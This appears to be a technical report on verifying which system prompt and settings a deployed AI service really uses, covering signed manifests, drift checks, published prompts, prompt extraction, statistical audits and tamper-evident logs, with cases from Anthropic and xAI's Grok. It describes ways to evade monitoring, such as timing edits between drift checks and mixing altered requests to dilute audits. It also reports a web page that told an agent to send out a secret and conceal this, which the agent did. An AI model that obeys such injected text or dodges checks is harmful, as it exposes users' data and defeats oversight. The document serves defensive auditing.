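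Practice seems to lag behind the specification. In the abstract of a talk scheduled for 6 October 2026, Sun and Evans (2026) of the computer maker Dell say that AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks" and list unsigned model files among the gaps. A format for signing models already exists, so the claim is too strong if it refers to formats. It is more plausible as a description of what companies deploy, though the abstract gives no figures.

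Prompts have less support, because no widely used standard seems to define a format for them. An operator can put a prompt file into a signed model package or make it the subject of an in-toto statement, and either will make changes to the file detectable. But a verifier's software can't learn from either that the file is the system prompt, which variables it contains, what values they may take or which model the operator tested it with. Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* lists ready-made predicate types for cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, including build provenance, component inventories and vulnerability scans. The in-toto project invites proposals for new types, so the lack of an agreed format is more of an obstacle than the technology.

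Government guidance has the same gap. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an inventory of an AI system's components should contain. Its 50 elements include hashes for models and datasets, but none for the system prompt. An operator could enter the prompt under "system components", but the guidance doesn't instruct it to, and the examples given there are models, databases and other software. Under the guidance, an author without access to the model file should also mark its hash as unknown, as the airline would have to do.

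In *I Spent 3 Months Solving a Security Gap Nobody Talks About*, the developer Aydogan recounts that a colleague's "minor" prompt edit changed a production system's tone and safety behaviour, and that his team needed two days to trace the fault to it. The tool he built issues separate signed statements for prompts, document collections, test results, routing rules and service targets, and checks how they depend on one another. Test results must refer to the exact prompt and documents tested, and routing rules must refer to test results. If someone edits the prompt after the tests, the old results no longer count for the new text. This would have helped the refund assistant's reviewers, whose manifest records which prompt is in the release but not whether anyone ever ran it.

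The tool includes a gate for Kubernetes, which runs and manages software across many servers. By default the gate blocks any release whose statements are missing or altered, though operators can set it to let such releases through while they are introducing the gate. Aydogan reports that it caught all 20 corruptions he planted, and that verifying 100 statements took no more than 27 milliseconds in 95% of runs. Because he chose the corruptions himself, the result shows that the checks work as designed but shows little about how well they would stop an attacker. The timing suggests that delay is no reason to leave prompts unsigned. He also states that the tool verifies files before deployment and does nothing while the model is answering.

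### Drift and the interval between checks

Someone with access to a server can still edit the template after the gate has admitted the release. To catch such edits, operators run a program that periodically hashes the files in production and compares the hashes with the signed manifest.

Suppose the airline checks the template every ten minutes. Someone changes "may" to "must" at 12:03 and changes it back at 12:07. The checks at 12:00 and 12:10 both return 438 and report a match. If the assistant answers 50 questions a minute and uses the edited file immediately, it sends 200 answers using an unapproved template, and the day's drift record shows no mismatch.

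If the airline checks every ten minutes, it has a 40% chance of catching a four-minute change that starts at a random moment. To be sure of catching it, the airline would have to check at least every four minutes, and it could still miss a three-minute change. Checking every ten minutes will always catch a change that lasts ten minutes or longer, but on average the change will have been live for five minutes by then.

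An insider who knows the timetable won't start at a random moment and can escape every time. The airline can deal with this by checking at unpredictable times. If it runs a check in any given minute with probability 1/10, which costs the same on average, the chance of catching the four-minute change is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

That is a little worse than 40% against an accident, but much better than zero against the insider. If the insider repeats the trick five times, the chance of catching him at least once rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

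Checking the file on disk may not show which prompt is in use, because many applications read their prompt once, at startup, and keep it in memory. A server that restarts at 12:05 loads "must" and may keep using it for days after someone restores the file, while every check of the disk reports a match. The program can request the text in memory from the running application, but the check then relies on the software under suspicion to report it accurately. Hardware measurements are meant to remove that dependence.

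### Settings that change while the release stays the same

A release doesn't contain everything that shapes an answer. Guan calls software attestations "offline and artifact-centric", meaning that they describe finished files rather than live requests. *MemLineage* (2026), a paper on the stored memory of AI agents, similarly points out that in-toto and SLSA don't cover text that a model derives from other text while it runs.

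The refund period is one such value, because the software looks it up for each booking. The airline can't put next month's fares into today's manifest, but it can include a permitted range, say 14 to 60 days, and have the software refuse anything outside it. This would block a refund period of 3 days, but not a change from 30 days to 20, which looks normal and gives passengers ten fewer days.

The manifest lists "false" for VOUCHER_FIRST, but this is only the value at start-up. If an employee later turns the flag on through a separate flag service, flags.txt still gives 043, and both the gate and the drift check pass. The drift check could also query the flag service, with the same ten-minute window. It would need a list of who may turn the flag on for which passengers, or it would raise an alarm at every legitimate test.

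In a staged rollout, the operator runs two configurations at once. Suppose 95% of requests go to the release with manifest hash 969, and 5% go to a version whose flag file reads "true" and whose manifest hash is 700. Both are signed and pass every check. The passenger can't tell from the manifests whether her answer came from the voucher version, because she would also need to know which version her request went to.

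The share of requests is also a poor guide to how many people the new version reaches. Suppose the new version gets 5% of requests. If the software picks a version at random for each request, the chance that a conversation with ten answers includes at least one from the new version is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If it assigns each passenger to a version once, the same 5% of passengers get the new version every time.

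### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults of 2025

Routing can also go wrong by accident, even when each server has the configuration its operator intended. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a fault. On 5 August 2025, some requests to the company's model Sonnet 4 began to reach servers configured for an upcoming feature that would process inputs of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). These requests were short and should have gone to other servers, and the answers were worse.

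| Fault | Began | Extent | Anthropic's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers meant for long ones | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | First deployed a fix on 4 September |
| A misconfiguration made unlikely tokens too probable | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share given | Reversed the change on 2 September |
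| New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected; no share given | Reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The share of requests that were misrouted jumped from 0.8% to 16% after a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, which was not meant to affect misrouting. For customers who reached the same model through other companies, the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

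About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can affect this many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of hitting the fault at least once. The routing was actually "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated bad answers while their colleagues noticed nothing.

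Users began to complain in early August. At first Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began. The first fix came 30 days after the fault began. The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. All the figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check them, although the complaints do confirm that something was wrong.

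A manifest would have done little against any of the three faults. In the first, a drift check would presumably have passed both groups of servers, since each had the settings meant for it. In the second and third, Anthropic had deployed the change, so a gate would have accepted it and a drift check would have compared production with a faulty reference. The compiler bug would have been especially hard to catch this way, because it depended on how many requests the hardware processed together and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next even though no file had changed.

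Anthropic's remedies therefore focus on testing behaviour. It promised more sensitive tests, and continuous quality tests on production systems to catch faults like the misrouting. Such tests can find faults that comparing files would miss, but they are slower and noisier than file comparison. At a fault rate of 0.8%, a test of 100 independently routed requests has a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request, and one poor answer among 100 looks like ordinary variation.

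### A changed default in 2026

Anthropic traced a later decline in quality partly to a default setting. According to its April 2026 report on Claude Code, which also covers the 100-word limit, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March. The setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers, and at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly weaker results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

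This change went through the release process. Anthropic had chosen the setting deliberately and explained it in a notice inside the program. The complaints were still hard to trace because this change, the 100-word limit and the bug that removed earlier reasoning each affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, much as the three faults had in 2025. Anthropic says it has since built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It has also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that Claude Code reads, to ensure that a change intended for one model applies only to that model.

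Users could choose a higher effort level, but most stayed on the default. An operator that builds on someone else's product can make the same mistake by recording a setting as "default" in its manifest. The entry's hash is then the same on 3 March and 5 March, although the setting has changed. The manifest has to record the value itself, and the operator has to send that value with each request.

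## Published prompts and outside tests of whether they are in use

A signed manifest helps the airline's own staff, but the passenger never sees it. She can read whatever instructions the operator publishes, then question the assistant and look for signs that it runs under different ones.

### What developers publish

Most large AI developers do not publish the system prompts of their deployed models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit, covers nine companies with evidence up to 3 June 2026 and lists only Anthropic and xAI as publishing theirs. It reports no transparency on this point for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and three Chinese developers. The 2025 edition named the same two publishers. It also noted that anyone can run the open models of Meta and DeepSeek with a prompt of their choice, but that neither company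 disclosed the prompt of its hosted service.

The institute's standard for full transparency requires the exact prompts used in deployed systems, a version history and an explanation of the main design decisions. But the index relies on public documents and a survey of the companies, so it can't establish whether a published prompt is the one in use.

Anthropic has published prompts since August 2024. According to its *System Prompts* page, they apply to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. The page doesn't cover Claude Code either, so it didn't show the 100-word limit that Anthropic added to that product's prompt in April 2026. The published prompts also leave out the descriptions of the model's tools. The developer Simon Willison pointed this out in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found it still true in 2026.

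Anthropic has published between two and four dated prompts for several of its older models, with the changes in bold, but only one for each model from the 4.6 generation onwards. Anthropic says this is because each model identifier now refers to a single fixed snapshot. The company can still edit the instructions given to a fixed model, so the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 may have changed since 5 February 2026. The website's prompt also includes current information such as the date, so even an accurate copy is a template, and the text the model receives changes every day.

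xAI's repository on GitHub covers more products. It has prompts for Grok on the company's website and on X, for the feature that explains posts, for the bot that replies to them, and for the text that xAI inserts ahead of API requests. The Future of Life Institute gives December 2025 as the date of the last update, some five months before it stopped collecting evidence. Either xAI left all these prompts alone for that long or it stopped publishing its changes, and the repository would look the same in both cases.

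These files are templates too. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces one from May 2025 that omits a line about searching the web if the disable_search switch is on, and adds lines about remembering earlier conversations if enable_memory is on. Readers of the repository can see these lines and conditions, but not how xAI had set the switches for a particular user.

Regulators have begun to ask for prompts as well. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories include the system prompt in a report on each of their most capable models. The report goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public, so the code doesn't require signatories to publish their prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it and have not published theirs.

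President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* of 23 July 2025 made ideological neutrality a condition for language models that US federal agencies buy. Vendors must also be open about ideological judgements built into a model, which they can do by disclosing the system prompt, among other documents. The order sets up no check that the disclosed prompt is the one in use, though an agency that discovered a false disclosure could end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

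### Grok's unpublished instructions of July 2025

Two weeks before that order, xAI's chatbot, Grok, ran for most of a day on instructions that were missing from the company's public repository. xAI had been publishing its prompts since the unauthorised change of May 2025, and it updated them over the weekend of 4 July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new prompts included instructions to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

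xAI made another change at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when it updated what it called a code path upstream of the Grok bot on X, meaning software that runs before a request reaches the model. According to xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the update unexpectedly restored a set of instructions that the company had meant to retire. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of its replies contained Nazi references that no user had asked for. xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours.

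To find the cause, xAI's staff tested Grok with parts of its instructions removed. They blamed three lines: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply as a human would without repeating what the post already said. According to xAI, these lines made Grok prioritize an engaging reply over its other values and reinforce any hostility already in a thread.

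xAI published this account late on Friday 11 July. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, compared it with the repository and found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He called the company's manual process for updating the repository inadequate and suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically on deployment.

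Automatic publication would prevent a forgotten upload, but it might not have caught these lines. If a separate program adds text to the prompt after the template has left the repository, there is no change to the template to upload. Suppose the airline's template ends with a variable called SERVICE_NOTICE, which staff fill in through another program with messages such as "The Athens office is closed today." If somebody types "Offer a travel voucher before you mention a cash refund," the model receives that sentence as part of its instructions, while the public file stays the same. Publishing a template therefore limits what the model is told only if its variables can't carry instructions, which rules out free text fields but allows variables restricted to a range of numbers, like REFUND_DAYS.

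The published prompt may also have led outsiders to suspect the wrong lines. On 8 July, while the unpublished instructions were live or had just been removed, Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Grok had moved to the right, and quoted an expert who attributed this to the change in its system prompt. Two days later Czopek described the new published lines and the antisemitic posts that followed them. Neither could have known about the lines that xAI later blamed. The published change may still explain part of what people saw, since Fortune's example was an answer about electing Democrats rather than Hitler. But xAI evidently didn't consider that change the main cause, since its revised prompts still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

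Outsiders cannot check xAI's account, because the company wrote the instructions, ran the experiments and deleted the text. It quoted the line about offending people as "tell like it is" in the full list and as "tell it like it is" among the three lines it blamed. The missing word doesn't change the meaning, but a cryptographic commitment to the rendered prompt from 8 July could match only one of the two versions.

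Publication works better when the edit is in the template itself. In mid-July, Willison (2025) linked to two commits that xAI had made after a different problem. The new Grok 4 model, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. In one commit, xAI instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and it later added the words "even when asked". Anyone could compare the wording before and after these changes.

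### Asking the model for its prompt

When a company doesn't publish its prompts, users can try to extract them from the model, and some of the results are convincing. According to in.gr, the instructions that the Icelandic hobbyist extracted include one that forbids OpenAI's programming tool Codex to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. The rule is strange, but it makes sense given that users had already noticed ChatGPT repeatedly bringing up goblins, and OpenAI had investigated. A generic instruction to be helpful and concise would be much weaker evidence, because a model could easily make one up.

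Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, planted a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and extracted it from 296. They could confirm the extractions because they had written the prompts themselves. The passenger has no known prompt to compare with the chatbot's output, and neither did the users to whom Grok quoted an instruction about South Africa in May 2025.

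Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of Grok 4, shows how ambiguous an extraction can be. A user asked for its system prompt, and the model replied that it could not show it. Asked whether this was because of an explicit instruction, it answered yes. At other times it began to print the prompt and broke off. This looked like a change of policy, because a co-founder of the company had said that it deliberately left its prompts unprotected. Willison then added two corrections. The interface might have failed to display the prompt, which contained formatting tags. When another user asked the model to write the tags with underscores, more text appeared. Heavy might also have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. The evidence was therefore consistent with a secrecy rule, a display fault or a search result, and the model's "yes" didn't show which was correct.

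A model with web access can find a prompt published on GitHub and recite it, even if it is running under different instructions. A match between the extracted text and the published prompt is then not independent confirmation that the prompt is in use. This problem will grow as companies publish more prompts. Testers can reduce the risk by turning search off and asking in several new conversations. Text that comes back word for word each time is more likely to come from the model's prompt than text that varies, though a model can also repeat a passage it memorised in training.

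A failed extraction proves even less, because operators can filter questions before they reach the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a filter that checks for extraction attempts, including those spread over several related questions. It takes about 33 milliseconds per question on average and doesn't need access to the prompt it protects. With such a filter, the airline could keep the voucher sentence from the passenger without instructing the model to hide it. Getting the assistant to recite the sentence would give her a lead worth pursuing, but failing to do so wouldn't show whether VOUCHER_FIRST is on or off.

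### Comparing answers under the claimed prompt

A tester can also ignore the wording and check whether the service answers as it would under the prompt the operator claims to use. Suppose the airline publishes a prompt without the voucher sentence and names the model it rents. A consumer group runs this prompt on the same model and asks for a refund five times, and all five answers mention cash first. The group then asks the live assistant five times, and four answers mention a voucher first.

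If both sets came from the same source, it would be a matter of chance which group each voucher answer landed in. There are 252 ways to divide ten answers into two groups of five, and in 6 of them all four voucher answers fall in the live group:

6 / 252 ≈ 0.024

Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 2.4% of the time, so the group would conclude, at the usual 5% threshold, that the two sources differ. Statisticians call this a permutation test.

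Testers rarely know in advance which feature of an answer to count, so the published methods compare whole texts. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a published prompt is in use. It is meant for companies that suspect someone else's chatbot is running their proprietary prompt. The software compares two groups of answers, one from the suspected chatbot and one generated with the known prompt. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, averages the lists for each group and measures how far apart the averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the groups many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. Levin and colleagues found that even minor changes to a system prompt led to measurably different answers.

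*Model Equality Testing* (2024), the paper behind the audit of 31 Llama endpoints, compares the text of answers directly. Its test lines up two answers and counts the positions where they differ. If answers from different sources differ in significantly more positions than answers from the same source, the test reports a difference. With an average of only 10 answers per question, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations the researchers tried. Those were alterations to the model, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how well the test would detect an edited prompt.

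*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported less encouraging results from applying the same kind of test to smaller models that a provider had compressed to save computing power. The detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the test's false-alarm rate when nothing had changed. Copies of the same model could also look quite different to the test when providers ran them with different software, even at a reputable company. The paper concludes that such testing can't be fully trusted.

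The best reported results come from *KBF* (2026), a method for checking whether a reseller serves the model it advertises. It detected all 155 substitutions that the researchers considered economically relevant, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have a 5% chance of raising none. *KBF* is also poorly suited to detecting changed prompts, because it aims to identify the model despite differences in how a provider deploys it, and its introduction lists prompts among the things that make identification harder. The better it meets that aim, the less sensitive it is to a change in the prompt.

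Another test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), takes only one answer per question from the service. But according to *DiFR* (2025), it compares that answer with many others, typically 100, from a local copy of the model, so only testers who have the weights can use it.

Gaps in what companies publish also make outside tests less reliable. To check Claude's website, a tester could send the published prompt through the API, where Anthropic doesn't add it, and compare the answers with the website's. But the model behind the website may also receive tool descriptions that Anthropic leaves out of its page. If even minor differences in a prompt change the answers, the two sets of answers could differ even though every published word was accurate. The tester couldn't tell this case from one in which the company had misrepresented its prompt.

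The result also depends on which questions the tester asks. An instruction to offer vouchers first should have little effect on answers about luggage, so an assistant tested only on luggage questions will probably pass.

Testers who can't reproduce the claimed configuration can compare the service with its own past behavior. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites Grok's three incidents in 2025 as a reason to do this. Its method searches for inputs on which the model is almost evenly divided between possible next words, so that a tiny change affects which one it picks. It then repeats these inputs at intervals and compares the outputs. The paper reports that, in tests on a collection of small changes to models, the method cost a thirtieth as much as the next best methods that use only the output text. Outsiders could then afford to monitor a service continuously.

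If someone had monitored Grok this way in July 2025, the monitor might have raised an alarm on the night of the 7th, hours before xAI's staff noticed anything, but it would not have shown what had changed. It might also have raised an alarm at every legitimate edit, including xAI's published changes from the previous weekend, and possibly every midnight if the prompt included the current date.

### How many questions are enough

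Outside tests get much harder when only some requests receive the altered prompt. Suppose VOUCHER_FIRST is on for a random 1% of requests, and a tester can recognise every affected answer. The chance that n requests all miss the voucher version is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 requests. But many affected answers will look normal, for example because the passenger asked about something else. If the tester can recognise only one affected answer in five, each request has a 0.2% chance of revealing the change, and the same calculation gives 1,497 requests.

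| Share of requests with the altered prompt | Requests needed if every affected answer is recognisable | Requests needed if one in five is |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 |

These figures assume that the software chooses a prompt separately for each request. If the airline assigns each passenger to a version once, 299 requests from a single account have only a 1% chance of reaching the voucher version. The tester would need 299 accounts, and perhaps a booking for each.

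They also assume that an unaffected answer never looks suspicious. If the model mentions a voucher first in one ordinary answer out of 1,000, a run of 1,497 requests has a 78% chance of containing at least one such answer even when the flag is off for everyone. A single hit is then weak evidence, and the tester has to show that hits occur more often than they would under the published prompt.

Testers also have little time. The July incident lasted 16 hours, long enough for a tester asking one question every five minutes to send 192. If a change affects 1% of requests, the tester has an 85% chance of catching it when every affected answer is recognisable, and a 32% chance when one in five is. The fault at xAI was easier to notice because Grok posted its answers in public.

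Methods that compare whole sets of answers suffer even more from dilution. The test in *Model Equality Testing* measures the squared distance between the average features of two sets. If a share p of the live answers comes from a hidden prompt and the rest from the claimed one, the live average moves only part of the way:

live average − claimed average = p × (hidden average − claimed average)

If only a fraction p of requests is affected, the squared distance between the answer distributions is p² times what it would be if all were affected. It falls to a quarter when half the requests are affected, and to one ten-thousandth when 1% are. The number of answers needed rises roughly as the squared distance falls, so a test that needed 10 answers per question when every request was affected would need about 100,000 at 1%. A dishonest provider can exploit this by randomly mixing affected and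 unaffected requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* treats such mixing as an attack on the audit.

### Why a difference doesn't identify the prompt

Suppose the consumer group collects enough answers to establish that the airline's assistant offers vouchers far more often than it should under the published prompt. The airline could reply that the prompt is accurate and that its supplier must have updated the model, and the group could not use the answers to refute this.

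In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) calls this the inference attribution problem and gives a short proof of one version of it. A model scores every candidate for the next word, and an exponential function turns the scores into probabilities. An operator's software can adjust the scores before the model picks a word. Camargo shows that such adjustments can produce any other set of probabilities, as long as words the model would never produce still have a probability of zero.

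Take the choice between the words "refund" and "voucher" at the start of an answer. Under the published prompt, the model picks "refund" 80% of the time and "voucher" 20%. With the voucher sentence in the prompt, the shares are 30% and 70%. To get the second result without the sentence, a programmer adds to each score the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old:

- refund: ln(0.30 / 0.80) ≈ −0.98
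- voucher: ln(0.70 / 0.20) ≈ 1.25

The exponential function turns these additions back into the ratios, so 0.80 becomes 0.30 and 0.20 becomes 0.70. The passenger would see the same behaviour with the hidden sentence or the adjusted scores. The hidden sentence would make the published prompt false, but the adjusted scores would leave it complete and correct. So even publishing the whole prompt truthfully can't rule out that she is being steered towards a voucher.

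Camargo extends the argument less formally to further training, retrieved documents, sampling settings and direct changes to the model's internal signals. The effects of all these can overlap. His examples of hidden commercial steering are hypothetical, and he offers no evidence that any provider does it. The proof also applies only to testers who see nothing but the answers. He accepts that timing, access to the model's probabilities or controlled experiments could narrow down the causes. For example, unlike an adjustment to the scores, a hidden prompt adds tokens for the model to process, so a customer who pays by the token might notice it on the bill.

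Controlled experiments can at least establish what a given prompt does, which tests of the live service cannot. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, through the API, under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. The newspaper concluded that xAI had repeatedly adjusted the public version of Grok in favour of conservative positions. If the model and settings stay the same between runs, a consistent difference in the answers comes from the prompt.

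Such a reconstruction depends on a complete record of the prompts. xAI adds its own prefix to API requests, so the reporters may not have controlled everything the model received. Rebuilding the Grok of 8 July 2025 from the published history would also leave out at least one of the lines that xAI blamed for that day's answers.

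## Logs and signed receipts of what was run

A log of every request preserves text that never reaches a public repository, such as the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts of 8 July 2025. Unlike manifests and outside tests, it can also show what the model received in a specific conversation, such as when a passenger asked about her refund.

### What one record has to contain

To reconstruct a single answer, the airline needs a record of:

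- the rendered prompt, including the conversation so far and any retrieved passages, or its hash if the airline keeps the text elsewhere
- the hash of the release's manifest, 969 for most passengers and 700 for those who get the voucher version
- the model version that the supplier reports in its response, as well as the one the airline requested
- the sampling settings as actual values, not as the word "default"
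- every tool call and its result
- the answer, and whether it came from a cache.

The manifest's hash shows which version the passenger got during a staged rollout. A prompt's hash is less useful than its text, because the hash can only confirm a text someone already has.

Logging tool results matters because they can contain instructions. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, gave an AI agent an invented secret and then asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page told the agent to send the secret to another address and not to mention it. The agent obeyed, and its answer gave only the opening hours. The record of outgoing requests showed that the agent had sent the secret, but only the stored tool result contained the instruction.

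*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for agents that carry out long tasks. Each record has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the model had read, the hashes of the agent's software, and the agent that delegated the task, if any. The system prompt has no field of its own, so an operator would have to add it to the sources or the software hashes. The design leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

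### Logging after the last insertion

A log entry contains the wrong text if it is written before the prompt is complete. Suppose the airline's software fills in the template, logs "You may refund" with the toy hash 438, and passes the text on. A second program then appends the word "later", so the model receives "You may refund later", whose hash is 574. Nobody has tampered with the log entry, but it records a prompt that the model never received. Such a log could have missed xAI's restored instructions of July 2025 for the same reason.

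The airline should therefore log the exact bytes it sends to its supplier, after all its own programs have finished processing them. It still can't see what the supplier does next. If the supplier returned a hash of the text the model processed, the airline could compare it with a hash of the text it sent. A mismatch would show that the supplier had added or cut something, but not what.

### From a plain log to outside witnesses

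Anyone who can write to a plain log file can change it without leaving a trace, so the log only helps people find mistakes that nobody wants to hide.

In a hash-chained log, each record includes the hash of the previous one, as Git commits do. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. But no later record stores the newest record's hash, so a change to that record would go unnoticed. Someone who controls the whole file can also change an older record and recompute every later link, as the airline did when it turned 428 into 016.

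A Merkle log lets an outsider check the history without downloading it. In a toy example, four records each contain only the state of VOUCHER_FIRST when a passenger asked a question. The states are false, true, false and false, and their hashes are 043, 774, 043 and 043. The log combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 31, adding the right one and keeping the last three digits.

- root at noon, after two records: 43 × 31 + 774 = 2,107, which leaves 107
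- hash of the two afternoon records: 43 × 31 + 43 = 1,376, which leaves 376
- root in the evening: 107 × 31 + 376 = 3,693, which leaves 693

An auditor who wrote down the root 107 at noon needs only the value 376, called a consistency proof, to confirm that the evening log still contains the first two records unchanged. If the airline had changed "true" to "false" in the afternoon, its evening root would be 032, and it would have to supply a value that leads from 107 to 032. In the toy version 715 would work, but nobody knows how to find such a value with SHA-256.

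The proof works only because the auditor kept 107. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a Merkle log of signed manifests, and its guarantee likewise holds only if the operator preserves and exports the roots.

A witness is an outside organisation that does the auditor's job automatically. It remembers the last root it saw, checks the consistency proof for each new one and adds its own signature. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines this signature as a statement that the witness verified consistency. Witnesses don't check what the records contain. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a device software log, where the witness couldn't tell whether the software was legitimate. Likewise, a witness would sign a log of false prompts if the consistency proofs were valid.

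Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which kinds of tampering each layer exposes. They altered a log of 10,000 records at ten positions and counted how often their verifier detected the tampering.

| Protection | Edited record | Deleted record | Reordered records | Second version of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hash chain | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
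| Chain and a Merkle tree for every 100 records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The same, with roots published on a blockchain | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The 9 in 10 figure understates how well the hash chain did, because the only position it missed was the last of 10,000 records. But the test seems to have left the stored hashes in place after each edit. An operator that rebuilt the chain and the trees from scratch could pass every check except comparison with the published roots.

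### Split views and a service tied to one log

The last column of the table covers the split view, in which the airline could keep two Merkle logs. It would show the log with the voucher records to passengers who already know about them, and the log without those records to the auditor. Each log is internally consistent, so every proof is valid for the person who receives it.

Once the two histories differ, the airline has to keep them separate forever, because no later root can be consistent with both. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft on public logs of messaging users' keys, therefore describes such a fork as permanent and easily detectable. But detection requires two readers to compare roots, and the passenger and the auditor may never be in contact.

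Witnesses make that comparison for them. Suppose all readers accept a root only if at least three of the same five witnesses have signed it. Getting two different histories accepted would take six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, with M witnesses and N required signatures, a split view needs at least 2N − M dishonest witnesses. If two signatures out of five were enough, the airline could show each history to a different pair of witnesses and get both accepted without any witness cheating.

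Shiina and colleagues prevent split views with hardware instead. Their system, CORDE, runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that isolate code and data from the machine's owner. It covers user data that leaves an AI service, for example in a web search, and works as follows:

1. A ledger program starts in one TEE and generates a key pair. The private key never leaves the program, and the provider publishes the public key.
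2. The AI service runs in another TEE and accepts only the ledger with that public key, which stays fixed while the service is running.
3. Before the user's software sends anything, it checks a hardware-signed report that the service runs the expected program and uses the expected ledger key.
4. Before any of the user's data leaves the service, the service records the exact content, the recipient and the reason in the ledger and waits for confirmation.
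5. When the user asks for her records, the ledger signs the number of her latest one together with a random value she has just supplied. Her software checks that it has received every record from 1 up to that number.

Without the fixed key, the provider could run two ledgers with identical software. Both would pass the hardware check, and the service could write to one while the user read the other. The random value in step 5 stops the provider from replaying an old reply that leaves out recent records.

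On AppWorld, a set of test tasks in which an agent makes repeated calls to outside services, CORDE raised the average time per task by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Each of the 723 tasks ran once with CORDE and once without. The increase comes from recording disclosed data, not prompts. The percentage is small partly because the tasks are long. One record took about 43 milliseconds, which would add 1.4% to a three-second answer. A log of full prompts would need a record for every model call, and many of those records would be larger than a search query.

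CORDE can't guarantee that the records survive. If the ledger loses too many of its machines, the user gets an error when she asks for her records, and she can't tell an accident from a deliberate shutdown. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid causing visible errors because errors would make users trust it less.

### When a record can survive a crash

A record can also be lost without tampering. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before writing it to disk. If the server fails during that time, the airline will have no record of an answer the passenger has already received.

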